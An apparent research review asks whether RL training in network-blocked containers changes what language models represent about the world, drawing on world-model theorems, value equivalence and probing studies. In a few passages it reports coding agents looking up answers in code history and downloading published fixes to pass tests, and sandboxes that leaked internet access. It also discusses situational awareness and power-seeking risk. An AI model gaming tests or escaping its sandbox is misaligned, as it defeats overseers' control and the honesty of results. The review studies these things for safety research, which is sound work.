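# Whether Training in a Restricted Action Space Changes What a Model Represents About the World

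## What the question means and the terms it needs

AI developers often train agents in closed computing environments, where an agent can run programs and edit files but cannot reach the internet. Such an agent has a restricted action space, meaning that it cannot take some actions that are possible in the wider world. It is unclear whether this training changes what the model represents about the outside world or only how the model uses what it represents.

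*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example at Amazon, which trains Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a language model with freely downloadable weights, to fix software faults. The model gets a description of a fault and a copy of the code, which it works on over many turns inside a container (a walled-off share of a computer, with its own files and programs). A second container then runs tests on the result, and the model earns a reward if they pass. In the later training campaigns, and now by default, network rules block all outgoing traffic from the model's container except replies to incoming requests and traffic to itself. In two weeks of October 2026, the company created 3.1 million containers for 122 training runs.

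Before its training in the container, the model had learned from a large amount of text, much of it from the web. It could presumably explain what a web server does and how a programmer downloads a missing library. That knowledge doesn't help in the container, where every download fails. Suppose that after enough training the model stops trying to download anything. It may have lost its understanding of the internet, or it may have kept that understanding and only stopped trying. Its behaviour in the container would look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the container.

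### Training, policies and sandboxes

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the several stages in which language models are trained. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large and varied collection of text. Yang and colleagues credit this stage with the model's broad knowledge of the world. Any later training on narrower data or tasks is fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates given examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempt, a person or program scores it, and training makes actions that earned reward more likely.

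For a coding agent this becomes a loop, which Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, an account of the Chinese company DeepSeek's training platform. The current model works on a task, the system scores the attempt from signals such as test results, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, give the arithmetic for a similar system. The model makes a group of attempts at one task. Attempt *i* gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and its weight in training is

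Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + δ)

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive weight makes the attempt's actions more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the weights are zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

This method's calculation includes only the tokens that the model wrote. The container's output, such as an error message after a failed download, serves as context and never as a target for prediction. RL of this kind therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to predict its surroundings, or to keep or discard what it learned earlier about the internet, so any change in that knowledge is a side effect.

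RL directly shapes the policy, the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does next. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(aₜ | hₜ, g), the probability of action a at time t, given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. The action space is the set of actions the policy can choose from. For a language model, that set is by default the whole vocabulary, which Yang and colleagues put at about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3. A container without network access removes none of these tokens. The model can still write a download command, but the command fails. The action space is restricted in the sense that the model can bring about fewer outcomes.

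Developers pretrain a vision-language-action model on images and text, then fine-tune it to output robot movements. Its output may be as few as seven numbers, six for the position and angle of the robot's hand and one for its grip, so the output itself is restricted.

A sandbox is a closed environment, often simulated, in which an agent's actions have no effect outside it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual setup for code as a fresh container for each attempt, destroyed afterwards. Sandboxes vary in how closed they are. A sample request on DeepSeek's platform lets the agent reach the public index of Python packages but blocks the one for JavaScript. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explains that codex-1, a coding model the company trained by RL, works in a container that has a network connection during setup but loses it before the model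 takes control. Some sandboxes are less closed than intended. When Yan and colleagues checked six containers labeled as having no outside access, all six reached the internet, because only a patched version of the software installed the block.

### Three senses of having a world model

A representation is a pattern in a network's internal activity that carries information about something. A world model is information inside an agent that predicts how its environment changes, including in response to the agent's actions. Researchers use "world model" loosely, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds two overlapping uses in the literature, interpreting the present situation and predicting what comes next. The container case also requires distinguishing between having such information and acting on it.

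In the weakest sense, a network represents a fact if the fact can be read off its activations. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover the fact from the activations. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require the probe to be simple because a complicated decoder could compute the fact itself. They also require that the same kind of simple decoder fail on the raw input. If the words "network unreachable" appear in the model's context, a probe for "this machine is offline" will do well but show almost nothing about what the model has learned.

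Predicting what follows an action is more demanding. Li and colleagues leave it out of their definition on purpose and cover only the current state of the world. Zhu separates passive prediction, which learns how things tend to unfold, from prediction that takes the agent's own action as an input, and warns that a model can produce plausible sequences without knowing accurately what actions do. (The theorems that tie an agent's abilities to its world model concern this predictive sense.)

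An agent uses a fact if the fact makes a difference to what the agent does. To test for use, researchers have to intervene. Li and colleagues cite a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable, and the output depended on that neuron. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

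A study can find one of these without the others. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations fall into two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. A fact is encoded in Z₁, but the later layers read only Z₂, so a probe can recover the fact even though the output does not depend on it. They also imagine a program that perfectly predicts every next position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, yet has nothing one would want to call a model of the game. The Amazon agent could show a third combination. When asked in conversation, it might correctly predict what a download command would do on an ordinary computer, but never use that prediction when choosing actions in the container.

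Li and colleagues suspect that, at best, one can find a "local" world model in a general-purpose system, one that operates for some inputs and not for others. A model may therefore represent a fact when a user asks about it but not while editing code as an agent.

### Four possible outcomes

In the mildest case, training narrows the model's policy but leaves its knowledge unchanged. Probes would then recover facts about the internet as accurately after training as before, and the model would answer questions about it equally well. The clearest test would be to restore network access and tell the agent that it is available. If the agent soon downloads what it needs, with little or no further training, then it retained the knowledge during the restricted training.

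Restricted training could instead erode representations or merge them. An agent that always works offline can respond the same way to "the remote server is down" and "this machine has no network", so training might merge the two into one internal state. Evidence for this would be a pair of situations that a probe can distinguish in the original model but no simple probe can distinguish in the trained one. The researcher has to fit a new probe to the trained model, because the old one can fail if the same information is now encoded differently. Poor answers to questions are weaker evidence, since a model recently trained to write shell commands may have become worse at answering questions without losing the facts. If brief retraining on a few questions restores its answers to many others, the model still had those facts before the retraining.

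Training could also leave a model's general knowledge intact but change its situational belief, which is its judgement of its own circumstances, especially whether its surroundings are real or simulated. If the original and trained models were given the same evidence about where they are, the trained one would more readily conclude that it is in a sandbox, even though both describe the internet equally well. This is a practical concern because some frontier agents reached real systems during tests in 2026.

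OpenAI's results for codex-1 show how hard it is to tell whether training changed what a model represents or only what it reports. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded the model for acknowledging missing resources and the limits of its environment. On artificial tasks that the model could not complete, the rate at which it correctly reported this rose from 0.15 to 0.85. The score alone is not enough to tell whether the model became better at recognising its circumstances or already recognised them and became more honest about them.

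Finally, training might produce new representations, for example of how a test suite is laid out or which commands work in a stripped-down container. In that case, a probe would succeed on the trained model and fail on the original, and intervening on what the probe found would change the agent's actions. Researchers can also look for new features with a crosscoder, a tool that finds one shared set of features in two or more models to compare their internals. A new skill alone does not show that a model has new representations, because a model can often acquire a skill through reuse (drawing on existing representations in new ways) without rebuilding (replacing representations or adding others).

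These four outcomes can occur together in one model. An agent might gain a detailed picture of its container, keep most of what it knew about the web, and still become too ready to assume that nothing around it is real. Success on the training task does not show which outcomes occurred. Du and colleagues raised the share of software faults that the same Qwen model fixed from 64.0% to 70.4% with one set of agent tools, but that gain is compatible with any of the four.

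### Three restrictions that arrive together

A sandbox usually restricts more than the agent's actions. The one Du and colleagues built limits actions with a firewall the agent cannot modify, and limits observations by hiding the code's history. It also rewards only one kind of task, software repair, based on a single pass-or-fail result at the end.

The reasons are practical. Before these defences were added, Du and colleagues caught agents looking up answers in the code's history, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and downloading the published fix in 1.9% of cases. The second figure is small, but it means the untreated agent sometimes used the internet when that helped.

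If training in such a sandbox changes a model, the missing actions may not be the cause. The model has also seen less and practised a narrow range of tasks. Each of these limits reduces coverage, the share of possible situations that appear in the training data. Zhu's notation separates the action space, the observations and the reward, so an experimenter could in principle vary one and hold the others fixed, but most studies do not do this.

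The obvious experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and files, with network access for only one. Platforms like DeepSeek's, which set network rules for each sandbox, make this feasible. The comparison would not perfectly isolate the effect of restricting actions, because an agent that cannot fetch web pages also does not see them. Closing the network can also change the reward. When Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference solutions under different conditions, 15 received inconsistent verdicts, 11 of them when outgoing traffic was blocked.

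### Why the answer matters

Much of the interest in this question comes from arguments about AI risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines a six-premise argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity, and makes strategic awareness one of the properties a system needs for the argument to apply. A planning system has strategic awareness if the models it uses in making plans represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could say what would happen if it had more computing power about as well as a human could, and would plan accordingly. AlphaGo does not qualify, because its models represent only the game of Go. Carlsmith lists preventing strategic awareness among the ways to control a system's capabilities, and notes that highly specialised systems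 may have less need of it. This gives some reason to hope that a model trained with few tools will end up with little strategic awareness. But he treats removing internet access as a limit on what a system could do even if it tried, and he thinks that training on large amounts of web text is ill-suited to limiting a system's understanding of its strategic situation. The Amazon model was trained on text first and in the container afterwards. If the container only narrows its policy, the protection may lapse once someone gives the tools back. To reduce strategic awareness, the training would have to erode the model's representations of what power makes possible, and changing its beliefs about its current situation would not do that. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compares Carlsmith's premises with its own and pairs strategic awareness with a different condition,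 that some systems will know what they are and whether they are still being trained or are already in use. An agent could have strategic awareness without meeting this condition if, for example, it understood very well what control of a computer would get it but was wrong about whether the computer in front of it was real.

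## Theory: what an agent must learn about the actions it can take

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have a model of its environment. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 claim that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit internal model because an agent can keep observing the world directly. If Brooks's claim held in general, an agent trained in a container might have no model of the container, let alone of the internet. The proof applies whatever the agent's design or training, so it is a useful starting point for asking how the available actions affect what an agent has to learn.

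### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with some fixed probability P. The agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. It receives a goal instead of a reward, and follows a deterministic policy that maps the goal and the history so far to an action.

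Goals consist of simple parts, such as reaching a certain state on the next step or at some later time. The parts can form a sequence, whose length is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any policy could have. For n greater than 1, such an agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

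|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) with P = 0.5 and n = 51, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so someone who knew only the policy could estimate the probability to within 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5), the bound rises to √(0.5/25), or about 0.14. Longer goals matter more than near-perfect success. At n = 5,001, even the agent with δ = 0.5 has a bound of about 0.014.

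The guarantee is weak for rare events. With P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the theorem does not rule out an agent that treats such an event as impossible.

### Reading the model off the policy

The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 30% of attempts, and an observer who does not know this figure wants to infer it from the robot's policy. The observer sets a goal that involves 25 attempts, each from the same starting state. If the robot's first move is action a, it meets the goal when at most k attempts succeed. If its first move is action b, it meets the goal when more than k succeed. Every attempt uses the same action in the same state, so the robot cannot influence the count, and the best it can do is pick the more likely side.

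The observer then repeats the question with k rising from 0 to 25. For small k the robot should bet on "more than k", and for large k on "at most k". A perfect robot switches at k = 7, because the chance of at most seven successes is 0.51 and the chance of at most six is 0.34. Dividing 7 by 25 gives an estimate of 0.28, close to the true 0.3. A robot with δ = 0.5 can make some bad bets, but its first switch must still come at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.24 and 0.32. Each attempt adds two parts to the goal (getting into position to try, then the outcome) and the first move adds one more, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51.

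The observer needs only the robot's first move under each version of the goal and never has to run the attempts. The procedure requires only a small set of such goals for each transition.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked well on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. These agents planned with an explicit model learned from their data, so the experiment shows that an observer can extract a model from choices alone, but not how readily an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

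A network computes its policy from its activations, so the information in this model must be somewhere in them. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a simple probe could read it, which was the test Li and colleagues proposed for a representation. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove a model exists in the policy and make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

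### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has goals it must achieve with its next action, the size of any transition probability can't be inferred from its policy, even if the policy is perfect. The agent only has to know which action is best for each target. If one action reaches the target with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, it should take the first, and it should do the same if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. If all actions in a state have identical effects, every choice is optimal, and the probability of reaching the target could be anything from 0 to 1.

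A coding agent works over many turns toward a distant test result, so it is not in this position. But it is also far from the agent in the main theorem, because its training rewards one kind of outcome. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the observation that general agents are not equally good at everything, and gives a separate guarantee for each transition, based on how well the agent does on goals built around that transition. This suits a sandbox better, because an agent might have to model the effects of editing a file quite accurately without having to model a command it rarely needs as well.

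### Random choices and hidden states

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and no agent sees the full state of a computer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions.

For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that answered every bet by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success. Its choices would carry no information. Below that threshold, the observer can still find the switch by looking for the point where the agent starts to favour the other side, though the estimate is worse. For P = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for a deterministic agent.

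More strangely, the result also holds when states are hidden, even if they all look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that after the opening bet the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it has unlimited time to reach the right state. It only needs to know which side of the bet is likelier. Since the goals refer to the true states, the agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because an agent with such goals doesn't need to know the true probabilities when every state looks the same.

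For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough, such as a choice between a run of r successes and a run of s failures. This weakens the objection that the theorem relies on goals too elaborate for anyone to train an agent on. However, the agent must still do well on goals about each transition the observer wants to recover.

### Taking an action away

The bound covers only the actions in the agent's set. The theorem's environment contains no probabilities for any other action, so an agent could meet the standard perfectly whether it represents such an action accurately, wrongly or not at all.

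A container is slightly different, because we can treat the failing download command as an action that always leads to an error message. The probability P that the file arrives is then 0, and the bound shrinks to zero when P is 0 or 1. A sufficiently general agent in the container must therefore learn with no error that downloads fail there, which is true of the container but false of most computers. The agent could also expect downloads to succeed on a machine that shows signs of a connection, since its policy depends on the history, but the theorem doesn't require it to.

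The theorem covers new goals in an unchanged environment, but reopening the network changes the environment. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. If two facts about a machine always change together, an agent can pursue any goal on that machine without knowing which causes the other, but it may make mistakes when someone changes only one. An agent that could achieve every possible goal inside the container might therefore still lack knowledge it needs outside it.

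Removing an action can also break the assumption that every state is reachable from every other. Suppose an agent deletes a library from its container. If it has a network connection, it can download the library again and repeat the deletion 25 times, but otherwise it can delete the library only once. No policy can then complete a goal that calls for 25 deletions, so doing nearly as well as the best policy requires nothing of the agent. The theorem may still apply to the part of the environment in which the agent can move back and forth, but it no longer covers steps that leave that part permanently.

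### Which wrong models are good enough

These theorems describe what a very general agent needs. For an agent with a narrower purpose, it is more useful to ask how wrong its model can be before its decisions suffer. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) makes this question precise.

An agent that plans for reward usually gives each state a value, which is the total reward it expects from there on, with each further step into the future discounted by a factor γ. It computes values by repeated updates. Given a policy π and any provisional scoring v of the states, one update replaces the score of state s with

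T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where A is the action that the policy chooses, r is the reward, S′ is the next state according to the model, and E is the average over what might happen. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of scorings, if they produce the same updates for all of them. They can disagree about everything else.

Grimm and colleagues show that shrinking either set can only enlarge the class of models that are equivalent to the truth, or leave it as it was. Removing an action removes every policy that ever uses that action, so more wrong models become good enough. They also bound the size of this class. With |S| states, |A| actions, known rewards, m suitably independent policies and k independent scorings, the equivalent models have at most

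|S| × ( |S||A| − mk )

dimensions, meaning numbers that are free to vary. With 16 states and 5 actions, m can be as high as 5 and k as high as 16. The bound is then 16 × (80 − 80) = 0, and only the true model remains. If the agent can no longer take one of the actions, m is at most 4 and the bound becomes 16 × (80 − 64) = 256. That is one number for each pair of starting state and next state under the missing action.

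So far the additional models are wrong only about the action that the agent has lost. A model can be wrong about more than that and still be good enough for planning, because a planner does not need correct updates for every possible scoring. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that the model give each policy its correct long-run value. They show that if a feature of the state never affects any policy's value, a model can assign that feature any behaviour, and an agent that plans with the model will still find an optimal policy. They argue that MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns roughly this kind of model.

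### A robot, a panel and a breaker

A hypothetical example shows how losing an action can make a feature irrelevant. A robot works in a corridor with four positions, collecting items at position 1 and delivering them at position 4 for a reward. Elsewhere in the building is a breaker, which other people flip with probability 0.1 at each step. The robot can see from a lamp whether the breaker is on. There are 16 states, one for each combination of the robot's position, whether it holds an item, and whether the breaker is on.

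The robot can move left, move right, pick up, deliver, and open a panel at position 3. If the breaker is off, opening the panel gives the robot a spare part and an additional reward. If the breaker is on, a safety mechanism sends the robot back to position 1. The robot therefore needs to distinguish all 16 states. The breaker matters even when the robot is far from the panel, because its current setting helps predict its setting when the robot arrives.

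If the panel is bolted shut, no remaining action has an effect or a reward that depends on the breaker, so 8 states are enough. The table of transition probabilities for the other four actions shrinks from 960 free numbers to 224. A model in which the breaker never moves, or moves at every step, leads to exactly the same deliveries as the true model.

Suppose next that the panel stays shut but a delivery earns a reward only if the power is on. The robot still cannot affect the breaker. But if it is holding an item at position 1, it needs three moves to reach position 4, and the power will be on when it arrives with probability 0.756 if the breaker is on now and 0.244 if the breaker is off. The two situations therefore have different values. At position 4 the best action also depends on the breaker, because the robot should wait for power before it delivers. The robot again needs all 16 states.

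The formal rule behind these counts is bisimulation. Robin Milner and David Park introduced it around 1980 in the theory of concurrent computer processes, according to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), and others later adapted it to decision problems. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes, where two views count as the same if the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, whatever the wallpaper. Because the definition covers every available action, removing an action removes a condition, so states that were bisimilar remain so and other states may become bisimilar.

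*Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives a related rule that doesn't require comparing states in pairs. The rule is to draw an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects, and keep only the variables from which some path leads to reward. With the panel shut, no path leads from the breaker to reward if deliveries are always paid, but one does if payment depends on the power.

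In practice, states are rarely exactly equivalent, and an agent may merge some that differ slightly. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) shows that the error in the estimated values is at most the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error, divided by 1 − γ. If the merged states differ by at most 0.01 on a measure that combines rewards and transitions, γ is 0.9, and the agent has fully solved the simplified problem, its values are off by at most 0.1. An agent can therefore ignore a breaker that matters only a little without adding much error to its values.

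### What the agent controls and what it is paid for

Another approach leaves out reward. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, define the control-endogenous state as the information that the agent can control or that affects its control. Everything else is exogenous, and in their formal setting it changes regardless of what the agent does. For example, the cars on the far side of a divided freeway are exogenous to a driver, but a system trained to predict its whole visual field would still model them.

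Their method shows a network two observations some number of steps apart and trains it to predict the first action the agent took between them. A bottleneck limits how much the network can retain about each observation. If the corridor robot is at position 2 now and at position 3 a step later, it must have moved right. Information about the breaker doesn't help with that inference, so the bottleneck makes the network discard it. The method requires data from an agent whose choices ignore the exogenous features, because otherwise those features would help to predict its actions. Lamb and colleagues recovered nearly exact states for a robot arm amid visual distractions, for a maze with other agents in it, and for a simulated house. But as *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) points out, the mathematical guarantee assumes finite sets of states and actions and deterministic effects of actions on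 the controllable part, which real computers and robots satisfy only loosely.

The two approaches give different results for the robot that earns nothing when the power is off. The breaker does not affect where the robot can go or what it can carry, so it is exogenous and Lamb and colleagues' method would discard it. Bisimulation keeps it because it affects reward. Under the theorem of Richens and colleagues, an agent has to model the breaker even when the breaker does not affect anything the agent can do, because the agent must handle goals of every kind, including bets on whether the breaker will be on at the next step.

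| Version of the corridor | States needed for reward (bisimulation) | Control-endogenous states | States needed for all goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel can be opened | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Panel shut, deliveries always paid | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Panel shut, deliveries paid only with power on | 16 | 8 | 16 |

Shutting the panel reduces what the robot needs to know only if its goals are also narrow. The same should be true of a coding agent, for which the status of an online package index is much like the position of the breaker. An agent that cannot reach the index and is rewarded only for passing tests can usually ignore whether the index is working, but not if it must also answer users' questions about package indexes during training. Amazon's containers, where blocking outgoing traffic changed some test verdicts, resemble the third version of the corridor.

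### Needing less and losing what is there

These results all concern the minimum an agent must represent. The true model is value equivalent to itself for every set of policies and scorings, so removing an action makes more wrong models acceptable but never excludes the accurate one. A robot that learned about the breaker while the panel still opened can keep representing all 16 states after someone bolts the panel shut, and it will deliver just as many items as a robot that represents only 8.

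An agent will discard surplus information only if something limits or penalizes keeping it. Lamb and colleagues use a bottleneck, and Rosas adds a penalty for each bit of information that the simplified state retains. In Grimm and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the limit was the models' small capacity. Models trained for value equivalence outperformed those trained to predict every transition, and the advantage was greatest when capacity was smallest. The RL calculation that Du and colleagues use for coding agents has no comparable term, so it does not penalize the model for keeping facts about the internet that it no longer uses.

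The theorems also ignore what an agent has learned before training in the restricted action space. They apply equally to a network never trained on internet text and to one trained on much of it, although only the second has knowledge from that text to lose. How much it loses depends on how gradient updates change features that no longer affect reward.

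## Agents trained from scratch in closed environments

A network that starts from random weights has no earlier knowledge to lose. Apart from what its designers build in, everything it represents after training comes from its training environment, so it shows what a network can learn in a closed environment. The theorems give only the minimum that such a network needs to represent. Researchers have also looked inside trained networks to see how much they represent. This work was mostly done between 2020 and 2024, with networks that are small by today's standards.

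### A board learned from moves alone

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, known as Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in transcripts of games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start full). The training data included no boards or rules, and no token stands for a colour or a flip, so the model could only represent which discs are black by computing it from the moves.

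After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A small nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with at least 25.4% on a network with random weights. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, so the representation affected its output.

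A linear probe, however, was wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. This was a problem because a more complicated probe might compute part of the board itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) resolved it by showing, with the same trained model, that a linear probe works well if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, puts the accuracy above 99% and cites a similar result for chess. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

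Having few possible outputs therefore does not force a model's representation to be small. Dubois argues that tokens are a model's interface, not its representation. Similarly, an agent with only a few working commands could represent far more about its container than those commands express.

### Maps and plans learned from reward

Othello-GPT learned by prediction, but a coding agent in a container learns from reward. Reward alone can also produce detailed internal models. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used RL to train agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and they sensed only their own movement. They still reached the target on 95.1% of attempts in houses they had never visited, and scored 62.9% on a measure of how close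 their paths came to the shortest ones. Agents without memory almost never succeeded.

A linear classifier predicted from the agent's memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the agent's last action had caused a collision, although the agent had no collision sensor. The researchers also copied an agent's memory at the end of a trip into a second agent, which then made the same trip. The second agent's efficiency score was 85.0%, and it typically cut out the first agent's detours. A second agent that started with a blank memory scored only 13 points lower, which was still better than the first agent, so the copied memory accounted for only part of the improvement.

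A separate network reconstructed floor plans from the agents' memories. The average overlap with the true plans was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memories came from an untrained network. These maps are rough, but the agents were rewarded only for approaching and reaching the target, not for building maps. The maps are also selective, since the researchers had more trouble recovering an agent's earlier positions from stretches where it had wandered off and come back.

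Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents that also had a depth camera. They suspect that agents that can see have easier ways to solve the task. If so, restricting what an agent can observe may lead it to represent more about its surroundings, because it has to rely more on memory. Similarly, a coding agent that cannot consult a library's documentation online may have more reason to remember how the library works.

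In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found plans inside an agent that solves Sokoban puzzles. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the environment. After 250 million training steps, the researchers fitted linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes had only 160 parameters each, and they did far better with the agent's activations as input than with the raw board.

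The arrows that the probes recover usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the agent began to plan an appealing route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent's behavior by changing these representations. This is evidence that an agent trained only for reward had a world model, in the predictive sense, and used it. But the probes recover the effects of actions that the agent is going to take, so they do not show that it could predict the result of a push it would never consider.

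### How breadth depends on coverage

These results do not establish how much of the closed world such models represent. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence on this question. Its example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and may choose any column that is not full. A model that picks columns at random, with no representation of the board, would still make legal moves more than 99% of the time.

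They therefore propose two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If the sequences lead to different positions, the model should identify continuations that are legal in one position but not the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to Othello-GPT and to a second version, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 games from human championships. They also trained their own models on driving directions in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths calculated with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, or random walks. The last column of the table gives the share of routes or games that stayed valid when the researchers replaced about one in ten of the model's moves with a random legal one.

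| Training data | Recognises the same position | Distinguishes different positions | Stays valid after detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Manhattan, shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

All three Manhattan models predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. Yet even the random-walk model implied a map with impossible streets. A probe can therefore succeed on a model whose representation of the world is badly incoherent.

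The two Othello models have the same rules and possible moves, as do the three Manhattan models. Their training data differs mainly in which positions it includes, since champions and efficient drivers avoid most of the bad ones. The amount of data also differs, with almost 180 random Othello games for every championship game, but the Manhattan results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The model trained on traffic data had 14 times as much data as the model trained on plain shortest paths and was as big as the random-walk model, yet it did about as badly as the plain shortest-path model.

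An RL agent generates its own training data, and as it improves it tries fewer bad moves, so its data may come to resemble the championship games. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects a learned model in *What model does MuZero learn?* MuZero plans with a model trained on the principle of value equivalence, so the model predicts quantities such as reward and does not have to predict what the agent will see. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft, and 20 to play the video game Breakout. They then ran every possible sequence of eight actions (four for the spacecraft and Breakout) through both the learned model and the real environment, starting from states the agents had reached, and compared the rewards.

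The model's error tended to be larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. A model saved early in training was also poor at evaluating the better policy that the same agent learned later, at least in the two control tasks. When the researchers removed the learned policy's guidance from MuZero's search of its model, the search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. That guidance normally keeps the search close to actions the agent already favours, where the model is more accurate.

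The agents could take the unlikely action sequences but seldom did, and that was enough to make the model worse at predicting the rewards of those sequences. This suggests that blocking an action may have little effect on what an agent learns about it if the agent would rarely have taken it anyway. He and colleagues limit their conclusions to MuZero and suggest that a model trained to predict observations might generalise better when data is scarce.

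Coverage also depends on how varied the environment is. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. They varied the number of training levels but kept the same nine actions. Agents trained on 100 levels completed more than 99% of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed more than 99% of both.

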